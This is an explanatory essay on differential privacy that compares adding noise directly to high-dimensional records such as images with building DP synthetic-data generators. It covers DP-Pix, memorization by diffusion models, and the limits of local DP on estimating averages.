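# Differentially private synthetic data as an alternative to adding noise to raw high-dimensional data

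## What differential privacy promises and where the noise can be added

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard that limits how much information released from personal data can depend on any one person's record. A data holder meets it by adding a measured amount of random noise at some point between the raw data and the release. The release may be a single count, a trained model, or a dataset of artificial records that resemble the real ones, called DP synthetic data. For example, a hospital may want outside researchers to train a diagnostic model on its scans but be unable to share them. It could add noise to each scan and release the noisy scans, or it could add noise while building a generator, a program that produces new scans resembling the real ones, and release the generator's output.

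Four computer scientists defined differential privacy (DP) in 2006, in a paper later published in a journal as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. In their setting, a trusted server computes the true answer to a question, adds random noise and returns the result. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used DP, according to the US standards agency NIST.

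Simpler protections than differential privacy have failed. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) describe how matching medical records without names to public voter rolls identified the records of the governor of Massachusetts. Publishing only totals can also reveal private information. Suppose Mr. X is known to be in a medical database. Someone could ask how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Each question covers a large group, but subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

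DP protects a person from the consequences of being in the data, but he can still be harmed by what a study finds about people like him. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurer may raise his premiums whether or not he took part. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without him.

### The definition

Write M for the randomized procedure, D and D′ for two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one record, and S for any set of possible outputs. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every such set,

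Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus the small allowance δ. For example, suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of patients with the sickle cell trait, with δ set to zero, and the published figure has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 300 without Mr. X's record. With ε = 0.1, his record can raise that chance to at most about 11 percent or lower it to no less than about 9 percent. The lower limit follows because the two datasets are interchangeable in the formula. With ε = 1, the upper limit is about 27 percent. With ε = 10, the multiplier is roughly 22,000, so the formula permits any probability up to certainty.

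Lecture notes from the University of Toronto express the same limit in terms of an attacker who must decide from the output alone whether a particular person smokes. When δ = 0, the probability that the attacker accuses a smoker is at most e^ε times the probability of accusing a non-smoker. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly accuses 5 percent of non-smokers can catch a smoker at most 13.6 percent of the time. This bound holds however much computing power the attacker has, and even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset.

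Nobody has settled how small ε must be. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a long survey of DP synthetic data written mostly at Google, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the privacy guarantee as strong when ε is under one and reasonable when it is under ten. The upper end of that range is hard to defend from the formula alone, as the example shows, and they also advise testing for leakage empirically, especially when ε is large. Vendors of privacy software may promise that their products make re-identification impossible. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organizations judge such promises.

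The second number, δ, allows for failures of the ε bound. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, explain its usual size with a worst case in which a procedure has probability δ, for each record, of emitting an output that could only have come from that record. Such a procedure would expose δn people on average in a dataset of n people, so a δ of one in ten thousand would expose an average of one person in a dataset of ten thousand. This is why the standard advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. Common DP procedures fail less abruptly than this, because a somewhat looser bound still holds when the ε bound fails.

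### What counts as one record

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, so the guarantee means little without a definition of a record. What the guarantee protects is called the privacy unit, which might be one image, all of one patient's images, or years of one user's messages.

Whether the guarantee covers each example or each person matters a great deal when people contribute more than once. The 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues describes a case in which each user supplies up to 20 training examples and the guarantee for a single example is ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴. The general conversion rule then gives a guarantee for each user of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The rule is pessimistic and the real leakage may be smaller, but a guarantee that lets the probability of an output change by a factor of e⁴⁰ provides no meaningful assurance. The same problem arises for a patient with twenty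 scans in the training set if the hospital protects each scan separately.

The unit of privacy can also be too large. Differential privacy allows each of several hospitals to protect all its patients as a single unit. But the best methods for text need at least tens of thousands of units, according to the 2026 survey by Ponomareva and colleagues, and it is hard to find that many hospitals.

Researchers define what it means for two datasets to differ in one record in different ways. Some make neighbours by adding or removing a record, others by replacing one record with another. If a query sums values between −1 and 1, adding a record changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing a record can change it by 2. For the same ε, the replacement version is therefore about twice as strong a promise, so two papers that both report ε = 8 may not offer the same guarantee.

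### How much noise, and how it adds up

Sensitivity is the most that one privacy unit can change a computed quantity. A count of patients has sensitivity 1. A sum of incomes with no upper limit has infinite sensitivity, since one person's income could change it by any amount, so the analyst must first clip every income to a fixed range. Clipping distorts the sum a little but makes a finite amount of noise sufficient.

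The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution that peaks sharply at zero and has a scale equal to sensitivity divided by ε. For a count with ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the typical error is about 3. That is one percent of a count of 300 and 0.01 percent of a count of 30,000. An attacker trying to learn about Mr. X by subtracting one noisy answer from another would be looking for a difference of 1 when the typical error is 4.

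The Gaussian mechanism draws from the familiar bell curve instead. For ε below 1, its classical version has standard deviation

σ = Δ₂ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where Δ₂ is the sensitivity measured as ordinary straight-line distance. It needs a δ above zero, and for a single count it is the worse choice: with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the standard deviation is 9.7. Its advantage appears when the output is a long list of numbers. Suppose the hospital publishes 100 counts and one patient could appear in all of them. The Laplace mechanism measures sensitivity by adding up the changes, which gives 100, and the noise on each count then has a standard deviation of about 283. Straight-line distance gives only √100 = 10, and the Gaussian noise on each count comes to 97. Images and neural networks consist of thousands or millions of numbers, so machine learning mostly uses the Gaussian mechanism.

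Every further use of the private data costs more. Under the basic composition rule the ε values add, and so do the δ values, so that a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 come to ε = 10. A sharper theorem bounds the total for k releases by

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

at the price of an extra failure allowance δ′. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵ the same hundred releases come to about 5.9. Training a neural network consults the data over and over, and specialized software now keeps the accounts with tighter bounds still. The sum does not grow if each release uses a separate group of people; the overall guarantee is then the weakest of the individual ones. But no accounting method makes repeated use free. Dwork and Roth describe a general law, which applies to every privacy technique, that overly accurate answers to too many questions eventually destroy privacy.

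### Who adds the noise

In central DP, a trusted holder collects the raw records, computes on them together and randomizes only the result. According to NIST, this requires trusting that the holder won't look at the data or share them, and that nobody will break into the server. In local DP, noise is added to each record before anyone collects it. OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains that this protects the data before they reach a server but makes totals less accurate.

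For a yes-or-no survey question, noise added by each respondent can cause much more error than noise added once by a trusted data holder. Under randomized response, the oldest local method, each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent at ε = 1, and the false answer otherwise. The analyst can correct for this known rate, but with 10,000 respondents the corrected count still has a standard error of about 96 people. If a trusted holder counts the true answers and adds Laplace noise once, also at ε = 1, the standard error is 1.4 people.

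### Four places for the noise

A machine-learning project passes from records to a trained model to that model's predictions, sometimes with synthetic records in between. Noise can enter at any of these points:

- In the records: noise on each image or table row protects the person behind it from everyone who receives the noisy copy.
- In the generator: noise in the making of synthetic records protects the real people from everyone who sees the synthetic ones, including anyone who trains a model on them.
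- In the training of the final model: noise in the training steps, usually by a method named DP-SGD, protects the training data from people who inspect or query that one model, while the raw data stay locked away.
- In the predictions: noise on the model's answers protects the training data from people who see only those answers, so the model must stay locked away too.

Protection is broadest at the top of this list, because anyone can compute anything from a DP release without further privacy loss, as long as they don't go back to the private data. It is also hardest to achieve there. Ponomareva and colleagues describe private predictions as the weakest form of protection and the one that may need much less noise. A synthetic dataset is harder to produce well than a single private model because it has to serve purposes that nobody has thought of yet.

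### Artificial records can still leak

A hospital that releases only synthetic scans can still expose its patients, because a generator can memorize its training records and reproduce them. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data is private without added noise a common and dangerous misconception.

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, measured how often diffusion models, which many current image tools use, reproduce the medical images they were trained on. They trained the models without DP on knee and brain MRI, coronary CT and chest X-rays, then had each model generate as many images as it had trained on. A second network compared the two sets and flagged a synthetic image as a copy if it was closer to a training image than 95 percent of the nearest real, unseen images were. On average, 37.2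 percent of the patient data reappeared among the synthetic images, and 68.7 percent of the synthetic images were copies. For one coronary CT model, trained on only 242 volumes, 91.7 percent were copies.

A "copy" could be a rotated or slightly blurred version, and a person who checked the detector's results found some mistakes. But the threshold would match only about 5 percent of training images to unseen real ones, so chance resemblance cannot explain a rate of 37 percent. Larger training sets, varied training images and smaller models all reduced the copying, and one older type of generator produced essentially no copies of the X-rays.

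Synthetic records can also reveal information about people without copying their records. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a known record was in the training data. *Validated Synthetic Patient Generation for Small Longitudinal Cohorts* (2026) includes a simple one on blood-clotting profiles from 23 patients. In each of 40 random splits, the generator used 15 profiles and the other 8 were held out. The profiles it used were closer to the nearest synthetic patient than the held-out profiles were, with median distances of 10.7 and 15.4. Sampling more randomly moved the synthetic patients further from the real ones, but it also damaged the correlations between visits that made the data useful. Membership would be harder to detect in a large cohort than in one this small.

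Larger tests have had similar results, though. Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production* describes the 2025 MIDST challenge, in which participants submitted more than 700 attack strategies against synthetic tables from diffusion models and found significant leakage in every scenario. *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* (Schaessens Coleman, 2026) introduces a privacy test of artificial genomes from the generator HAPNEST, using CanPath, Canada's largest population health cohort.

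*SynQP* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic health data, found that adding DP to the generator consistently lowered the risks of membership inference and identity disclosure. A generator therefore needs noise too, along with the clipping, privacy accounting and loss of quality that come with it. Adding noise to the scans themselves would take only a few lines of code and no generator, and researchers would at least receive images of real patients.

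## Adding noise to the images themselves

Direct noising adds DP noise to each image and releases the noisy version. It grew out of two ways of hiding a face in a photograph. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and pixelization replaces each square block of pixels with the block's average colour. Both are deterministic, so neither can satisfy DP, and both can fail in practice. In *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) approximately reversed blurring by searching for an image that the same software would turn into the same blurred result. Coarse pixelization discards too much detail to be reversed this way, but an attacker who has labelled, pixelized photographs of a group of people can train a neural network to recognize them in that form without reconstructing their faces.

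### How DP-Pix works

Liyue Fan (2018), in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, proposed the best-known remedy, DP-Pix, which pixelizes an image and then adds random noise to each block. Differential privacy usually compares datasets that differ in one record, but here the data may be a single photograph. Fan therefore defined m-neighbourhood, under which two images of the same size are neighbours if they differ in at most m pixels, where the image's owner chooses m. Anything that fits into m pixels, such as a licence plate or a distant pedestrian, is then protected at privacy level ε. Nobody has to find it beforehand, because the guarantee holds for every possible set of m pixels.

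In a greyscale image, each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If m pixels can each change by 255, the sensitivity of the whole image is 255m. With m = 16 and ε = 0.5, the Laplace mechanism would add noise with a scale of 255 × 16 / 0.5 = 8,160 grey levels to every pixel. This is 32 times the full range of pixel values, so the noise would completely hide the picture.

Averaging first helps because one pixel has little influence on an average. DP-Pix cuts the image into cells of b by b pixels, so that each pixel counts for only 1/b² of its cell's value and the sensitivity falls to 255m/b². The noise scale is then

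255m / (b²ε)

With Fan's default cells of 16 by 16 pixels, this comes to about 32 grey levels. DP-Pix adds the noise to each cell's average, raises any result below 0 to 0, lowers any above 255 to 255, and fills the cell with that shade of grey. Processing a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels took 66 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Fan reports that a viewer can still recognize the place and count the pedestrians in street scenes of that size, but a portrait of 92 by 112 pixels is reduced to 42 grey squares.

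Sixteen pixels is very few, though. In Fan's examples, a pedestrian takes up about 360 pixels and the area around the eyes in a small portrait about 120. To keep the noise at 32 grey levels with ε = 0.5, a cell must contain sixteen times as many pixels as the feature being hidden. Hiding the eyes would take cells of 1,920 pixels, and only about five would fit in the portrait. Hiding the pedestrian would take cells of about 76 by 76 pixels, each a single shade of grey, and the pedestrian would take up one sixteenth of a cell.

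Hiding the whole face requires setting m to 10,304, the number of pixels in the portrait. With 16-by-16 cells, the formula gives a noise scale of about 20,500 grey levels. More than 99 percent of the cells would come out pure black or pure white, almost at random. A white cell would stay white 50 percent of the time, and a black cell would turn white 49.4 percent of the time. Larger cells don't solve the problem, because even if DP-Pix averaged the entire portrait into one grey square, the noise scale would still be 510.

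The guarantee also applies equally to what the owner wants to hide and what the recipient wants to see. In a hospital scan, a tumour that covers m pixels or fewer gets the same protection as the pedestrian. At ε = 0.5, a radiologist who wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy noised scans can catch at most about 8 percent of such tumours, and the same limit applies to any software.

### How well it hides faces

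Fan tested the method on a public collection of 400 portraits, ten each of 40 people. The attacker trains a neural network on eight noised portraits of each person, labeled with their names, and tries to name the person in each of the remaining 80 noised portraits. *Differential Privacy for Image Publication* (Fan, 2019) repeated the test with a second method, DP-Blur, which runs DP-Pix with small cells of 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges the result to the original size and blurs it heavily. Both methods protected 16 pixels. The table gives the share of the 80 portraits that the attacker named correctly.

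| Noise | DP-Pix | DP-Blur |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain pixelization or blur) | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| ε = 1 | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| ε = 0.5 | 43.75% | 7.5% |
| ε = 0.1 | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Random guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Noise makes the attack harder. At ε = 0.1, the attacker named three of the 80 portraits under DP-Pix, while guessing would name two on average. But ε = 1 is a strong guarantee by the usual standards, and it did not stop the attacker from naming 62 of the 80 portraits.

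The guarantee at ε = 1 applies to pictures that differ in 16 pixels, but portraits of two different people can differ in all 10,304, which is 644 times as many. Each additional 16 pixels multiplies the permitted ratio of probabilities by e^ε, so the limit for two such portraits is e⁶⁴⁴ at ε = 1. Even at ε = 0.1 it is about e⁶⁴, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

Real faces don't differ by the full 255 levels at every point, so the actual ratios are smaller. If two people's portraits differ by 30 grey levels in each of the 42 cells, the noised image could be up to about e⁷⁹ times as likely under one portrait as under the other at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, where the network did little better than chance, the ratio could still be up to about e⁸, or nearly 3,000. The low rate at that setting therefore describes only one network and 80 pictures, and a better attack might raise it.

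DP-Blur's results also show that ε is only loosely related to an attacker's success at recognition. At ε = 0.5 both methods give the same formal guarantee, yet the attacker succeeded almost six times as often against DP-Pix as against DP-Blur. DP-Blur's smaller cells need sixteen times as much noise, and the blur obscures the remaining detail.

Recognition rates also depend on the photographs. Croft, Sack and Shi (2021), in *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy*, tested an attack on pictures of roughly 500 people with varied poses, lighting and backgrounds. With 16-by-16 cells, their network identified fewer than 2 percent of the pictures correctly. They attribute this to the pixelization, which they say prevents recognition even without noise. In Fan's test, however, 96 percent of the portraits were still identified after plain pixelization with cells of the same size. A data owner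 who relied on one such test could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method, depending on the photographs used.

### Moving the noise away from the pixels

Adding noise to pixels damaged picture quality, so researchers looked for other places to add it. *Perceptual Indistinguishability-Net (PI-Net)* (2021), which presents a method for disguising faces, describes DP noise on pixels as catastrophic for image quality and gives this as the reason for Fan's next method.

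*Practical Image Obfuscation with Provable Privacy* (Fan, 2019) introduced that method, which uses a standard piece of algebra called singular value decomposition. The decomposition writes an image as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number called a singular value, which gives the pattern's strength. A few strong patterns contain most of the picture, so the method keeps only those, adds noise to their singular values and rebuilds the image. Its guarantee is a variant of DP called metric privacy, in which the permitted ratio is e^(ε × d), where d is the distance between two images' lists of singular values. This makes similar images hard to tell apart, but the guarantee is much weaker for very different ones.

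Croft and colleagues point out that the noise changes only the strengths, and that the untouched patterns could reveal information about the person. They did not test this, but Reilly and Fan's *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation* gives some reason for concern. On the same 40 faces, an attacker identified between 56 and 63 percent of the images at every ε tested from 0.1 to 10. The rate barely changed over this hundredfold range, as one would expect if much of the identifying information came from the patterns. At ε = 0.05 it fell to 3 percent, so enough noise on the strengths can still prevent most identifications.

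Images with noise added to their singular values can remain useful for some tasks. Reilly and Fan also tested the method on images of eyes, which virtual-reality headsets record to track a user's gaze. These images show the iris, which can identify the user. At ε = 0.5, estimates of gaze direction were off by an average of 2.6 degrees with noise on the singular values and 5.8 degrees with DP-Pix, and neither method produced an image that matched the owner's stored iris. At ε = 0.1, DP-Pix was more accurate, with an average error of 4.4 degrees compared with 21.5 degrees for noise on the singular values.

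The same comparison includes Snow, a method that turns a random share of the pixels grey and publishes the rest unchanged. Formally, it satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ equal to the share of unchanged pixels. A δ of 0.8, which is far larger than usual, means that each pixel has an 80 percent chance of being published unchanged. At that setting, 10 percent of the published eye images matched the owner's iris. After Reilly and Fan applied a median filter, a common tool for removing specks that any recipient could use, 77 percent matched. The filter did not weaken the formal guarantee, which already allowed most of each image to be published unchanged.

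Croft and colleagues also added noise to the pixels, but they chose the output with the exponential mechanism, a standard DP tool that selects one result at random from a list and gives better results higher odds. Better results here are images that look more like the original to a human viewer, as measured by structural similarity. The list of possible images is far too long to search, since even a colour picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 256³⁰⁰ possible versions. The method therefore works on blocks of 3 by 3 cells, one colour channel at a time, and allows each cell only four levels of brightness, which leaves 262,144 options per block.

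The results looked better than those of Laplace noise, especially at what Croft and colleagues call strong levels of privacy, meaning an ε below 1,000. Their values are this large because the privacy budget covers the whole image. By Fan's formula, a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels with 16-by-16 cells needs a noise scale of about 49 levels at ε = 1,000, which leaves some of the image visible. At ε = 1 the scale would be about 49,000. Croft and colleagues acknowledge that their values are very large and suggest that a guarantee based on distance, like metric privacy, may suit pixels better. But ε = 1,000 allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰⁰ between two arbitrary images. This is effectively no limit, so an owner who wants to hide a whole person cannot rely on it.

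### Drawing a different face

The other method from Croft and colleagues produces a sharp picture. They trained a neural network to generate faces from a list of numerical features. To hide someone's identity, the method adds Laplace noise to that person's features, and the network generates a face from the noisy features. The result looks like a photograph of a person who doesn't exist. The network can keep the original facial expression or gender by taking it as a separate input without noise.

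The guarantee again depends on distance, this time between lists of features, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two faces at a distance of 0.01, an ε of 300 permits a ratio of e³, or about 20. At a distance of 1, it permits e³⁰⁰. Croft and colleagues suggest looking at small distances but do not specify one, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how close together the network places different people.

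They compared this method with an older family called k-same, which replaces each face with an average of k faces so that an attacker has at most a one-in-k chance of picking the right person. This guarantee fails if someone uploads the same photograph to two websites and each site averages it with a different group. The attacker can then look for people in both groups, and in the experiment this raised the success rate well above one in k. With DP noise, a second release also helped the attacker, but the privacy loss stayed within the sum of the two ε values. When ε was below about 300, the second release helped only marginally.

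The experiments used two collections of frontal photographs, each showing about 70 people in matching shirts, and the network was trained on the same people it later disguised. The noise protects the list of features but not the photographs used to train the network. To disguise anyone else, the method first has to approximate their face by blending faces from the training photographs.

### Finer cells where the people are

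Researchers still work on adding noise directly to pixels because it is fast and needs no trained generator. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, November 2025) adapts DP-Pix for video cameras in places such as care homes. Liu's program runs on a graphics processor and handled Fan's two street videos 13.3 and 31.5 times as fast as Fan's original, at about 1 and 2 milliseconds a frame. It uses a mask to separate people from the background, then applies small cells to the people and large cells to the background, adjusting the noise so that ε is the same everywhere.

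Liu tested whether a standard program could still find the people in the noisy photographs. With ε = 0.5, m = 32, and cells of 4 by 4 pixels on the people and 32 by 32 in the background, the overlap between the program's outlines and the true ones was 0.949, where 1 is a perfect match. On the untouched photographs it was 0.957. When all the cells were the same size, the overlap was close to zero.

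The noise levels suggest that the recovered outlines come from the mask, which the program computes from the original image and uses, and even stores, without adding noise. By the formula, the background receives noise with a scale of 16 grey levels and the people receive noise with a scale of 1,020. At that higher scale, nearly nine in ten of the small cells must come out pure black or white. Each person becomes a patch of static against a fairly smooth background, and software can trace the edge of the static. Liu's proof of privacy takes the mask as given, so if changing m pixels changes the mask, the stated ε does not cover what the mask reveals.

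A visible outline may be just what someone needs to detect falls in a care home. Liu acknowledges that the method does not prevent recognition from cues such as body shape. A separate test measured face recognition using 100 celebrities, with one clear photograph of each for comparison. A face-recognition program matched 89 percent of unprotected pictures to the right person. When noise was added with ε = 5, background cells of 16 by 16 and face cells of 4 by 4, it matched 43 percent. At ε = 0.1 it matched 1 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

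Those figures are for m = 1, so the guarantee covered one pixel. Liu chose m = 1 because more noise would have pushed every result down to about 1 percent and hidden the differences between settings. The attack was also weaker than Fan's, since the recognition program had never trained on noisy images.

### Altering a picture or making new ones

Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin (2021), in *Private sampling*, use photographs of faces to explain why noise is a poor way to protect data. One could add noise to each photograph, or blur it, until nobody can identify the people. Even if no one ever finds a way to remove the noise, the images may by then have lost the details that made them worth studying. Boedihardjo and colleagues prefer synthetic data, which should keep the statistical properties of the whole collection.

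Boedihardjo and colleagues offer the face example as an illustration and report no measurements for it, but the noise calculation for DP-Pix supports their point when the aim is to hide a whole face. Their objection is to noise in general. They also cite the test releases for the 2020 US census, in which DP noise damaged the statistics for small populations such as tribal nations. The Census Bureau had added that noise to counts, not to individual records. Most private generators also add noise at some stage, and Boedihardjo and colleagues went on to design one that draws its records at random without adding any. The face example supports moving the noise out of the individual images, but it doesn't show that using a generator avoids the loss of accuracy.

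Synthetic images also serve a different purpose. Croft and colleagues distinguish between hiding an identity in a given picture and producing new pictures. Someone who hides a face wants to keep the rest of the image, such as the street, the posture and perhaps the expression, but a generator's images do not correspond to particular originals. A mapping company that wants to publish a view of a certain street without exposing a passer-by cannot use a realistic picture of some other street.

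Fan had made a related case for direct noising in 2019. A private generator needs a large collection of training images, so an owner with only a handful can't train one, whereas DP-Pix works on a single picture. Video is difficult for a different reason. One person may appear in hundreds of similar frames, so protecting each frame separately does little for that person.

Adding noise directly to video is also difficult because the privacy losses from separate frames add up. One of Fan's test videos has 795 frames, so at ε = 0.5 per frame, simply adding the losses for someone visible throughout gives a total ε of nearly 400. Fan suggests adding noise to the face once, in the first frame, and pasting the same noisy patch over it in every later frame. This stops the loss from growing but also removes changes of expression, and Fan calls it only a first solution.

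Direct noising can also suit large collections if the private part of each image is small and irrelevant to the task. Mahloujifar and colleagues obscured only the faces in general-purpose image collections and trained models on the result. For most tasks, the models were only slightly less accurate with a variant of DP-Pix than with ordinary blurring. They judge that the variant can't be reliably reversed at suitable settings, although the reversal attack they describe works only on methods without randomness. They are also sceptical of the alternative because they think releasing whole datasets under DP is very hard, with good solutions only for restricted cases such as tables.

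Their approach leaves everything outside the face unchanged, so a football player with a hidden face may still be recognizable from the team's uniform and shirt number. It also requires identifying which part of the image is private. In a brain scan or chest X-ray, the anatomy that might identify the patient occupies the same pixels a diagnostic model has to learn from.

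## Why the noise grows with dimension and how pooling records reduces it

How much noise it takes to hide a whole record, such as a chest X-ray, depends on how different two records can be. Suppose a record consists of d values, each between 0 and 1. Two records can differ by 1 in every value, which puts them a straight-line distance of √d apart. Under local DP this distance is the sensitivity, because a noisy record must be almost as likely to have come from any other record. The Gaussian mechanism then gives each value noise with standard deviation

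σ = √d × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This formula only covers values of ε below 1. With ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise is about 4.84 × √d. All the Gaussian figures below use these settings.

MNIST, a standard test collection in machine learning, contains 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values, so two images can be up to 28 apart (the square root of 784), and each pixel needs noise with a standard deviation of about 136 times the full range from black to white. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and needs noise of about 1,880 times the range. For MNIST, the Laplace noise that DP-Pix uses would be larger than the 136 figure, with a standard deviation of about 1,109 times the range on each pixel.

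The noise on each pixel has to grow with the number of pixels because an observer can combine evidence from all of them. Suppose each pixel received noise of 4.84, which is enough to protect a single value. An observer who had to decide whether the original was all black or all white could average the 784 pixels and be right 99.8 percent of the time. With noise of 136, the same observer would be right 54 percent of the time.

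A program that learns from the noisy images faces the same limit. Given a noisy image made from either a particular 3 or a particular 8, with the two originals 10 apart, it could identify the right one at most 51.5 percent of the time. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that machine learning practitioners seldom add noise to the input data because the amount of noise may make learning impossible.

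### Two ways to average 60,000 digits

A large collection of noisy images can still reveal something because independent errors partly cancel. If 60,000 people each add noise of 136 to each pixel of one digit and an analyst averages the results, the error in each pixel falls by a factor of √60,000, or about 245, to 0.55. This is still more than half the distance from black to white.

A trusted holder could instead average the original images and add noise once. Replacing one image with another moves the average by at most 28/60,000, or about 0.0005, so noise of 0.0023 per pixel gives the same ε and δ. This noise is about as large as the sampling error, since a pixel's average over a sample of 60,000 digits can differ from its average in the wider population by about 0.002.

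The two errors differ by a factor of √n, which is about 245 for n = 60,000. When each person adds noise separately, the total noise grows with √n and the sum of the images grows with n, so the error in the average is σ/√n. A trusted holder adds noise once, enough to hide one person's contribution. This noise doesn't grow with the number of people, so the error in the average is σ/n. To match the trusted holder's accuracy, the analyst would need 60,000² noisy images, or 3.6 billion.

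Both errors contain a factor of √d, so the advantage of pooling does not depend on the dimension d. But the dimension still determines whether either result is usable with the available records.

### A limit on every local method

Other ways of randomizing a record might do better than Gaussian noise, but Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016) proved a limit on how much better in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*. In their setting, each of n people holds a list of d numbers whose Euclidean length is at most r. Each person randomizes their list under local DP with ε at most 1, and an analyst estimates the population average from the results. Duchi and colleagues studied the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the population that is hardest for it.

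Without privacy, the squared error is at most r²/n. Under local DP, the minimax squared error is proportional to

r² × d / (nε²)

unless n is so small that the estimate is no better than a fixed guess. The effective sample size therefore falls from n to about nε²/d. At ε = 1, the 60,000 noisy digits are worth roughly 77 clean ones, and at ε = 0.5 roughly 19. If they were colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, all 60,000 together would be worth less than one clean image. These are orders of magnitude, because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

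The same three researchers gave a rough explanation in an earlier paper, *Privacy Aware Learning* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013). A record with d values contains about d bits of information, and local DP lets through only about ε² bits, so each person contributes about ε²/d of a record.

The 2016 result for averages assumes that each person randomizes a record without seeing anyone else's response. Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, removed that assumption. Their bound holds for any number of rounds, even if people adapt to earlier responses, and for versions with a sufficiently small δ. For larger ε, the effective sample size is about nε/d until ε reaches d. At ε = 10, which is already a weak guarantee, the 60,000 digits would have an effective sample size of roughly 765. Duchi and Rogers found the same reduction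 in effective sample size for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier.

### What the limit leaves open

The theorem allows methods that improve on plain noise by a constant factor. Duchi and colleagues designed one that works like randomized response for directions, replacing a record of length r with a random vector of a fixed, much greater length. At ε = 1, the new vector points to the same side as the true record 73 percent of the time, the same rate at which randomized response gives the true answer, and to the opposite side otherwise. For the digits, with pixel values measured from mid-grey, their formula gives an error of about 38 times the pixel range in each image, compared with 136 for Gaussian noise. The error in the average falls from 0.55 to about 0.16. On survey data about drug use, a related method had roughly one-fifth the mean squared error of Laplace noise.

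Refining such methods further would gain little. *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (Asi, Feldman and Talwar, 2022) proves that, for records of fixed length, an algorithm called PrivUnit has the smallest worst-case error of all methods that finish in one round and give the right answer on average. Applied to the digits at ε = 1, PrivUnit would bring the error in the average to about 0.14, still some 60 times the trusted holder's error. The paper also notes that allowing a small δ makes no significant difference in the local setting.

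Known structure in the data can help much more. The general bound assumes that the values in a record are independent, so that one pixel reveals nothing about the next. Duchi and Rogers describe an extreme case where everyone's record is either a known pattern or its exact negative. Each person then needs to randomize only one yes-or-no answer, so the noise needed for privacy no longer grows with dimension.

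Real images are not that simple, but neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Suppose researchers had already learned from public images how to describe a digit adequately with ten numbers between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise on each number would be about 15 times its range, so nobody could read an individual digit, but the error in an average of 60,000 records would be about 0.06. A trusted holder could still reduce that error to about 0.0003. Reducing the dimension makes averages more accurate but leaves each record hidden, as the guarantee requires.

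Structure in the data helps less when the analyst does not know it in advance. Duchi and colleagues studied a case in which the average is zero for all but one of the d values, and the analyst does not know which one. The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of d without privacy, but slightly faster than d with one-round local DP. Duchi and Rogers describe a way around this when n is much larger than d. The analyst uses half the people to find the value with the nonzero average, then asks the other half about that value alone.

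Another option is to protect less. The 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues reports that full local DP has proved so difficult that researchers have tended to use weaker versions of it. One method for text represents each word as a list of numbers, adds noise to the list, and replaces the original word with the one closest to the result. As with metric privacy for images, the protection weakens as two texts become more different. When only the label on each record is private, only the label needs noise. For example, an advertiser may treat the content of an advertisement as public and randomize only the record of whether a user clicked on it.

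### What a generator needs from the data

These limits on local methods do not apply to a trusted holder who pools the records first. Pooling suits synthetic data because a generator can be built from quantities that combine many people's records, without releasing a readable version of any individual record. For a table these can be counts, and for a neural network they can be sums of gradients, the adjustments to the model computed from each training example.

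*From Easy to Hard* (2025) introduces DP-FETA, which averages a random batch of private images and adds Gaussian noise to the average. The sensitivity is a fixed limit divided by the expected batch size, so larger batches need less noise. DP-FETA repeats this to make a small set of noisy averages and trains a diffusion model on them first, so that the model learns simple features before harder ones.

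The average of many different digits is a grey blur, so a generator also has to learn which pixels tend to be bright together. One measure of this is the average product of two pixels, which lies between 0 and 1. If noise were added to each digit separately, multiplying two pixels would also multiply their noise, giving an error of about 18,400 per image and 75 in the average over 60,000 images. If each person instead added noise to the products for all 306,936 pairs of pixels, the error in each average would be about 11. A trusted holder could publish the averages for all the pairs with an error of about 0.045 each. Only the trusted holder's averages would be accurate enough to use.

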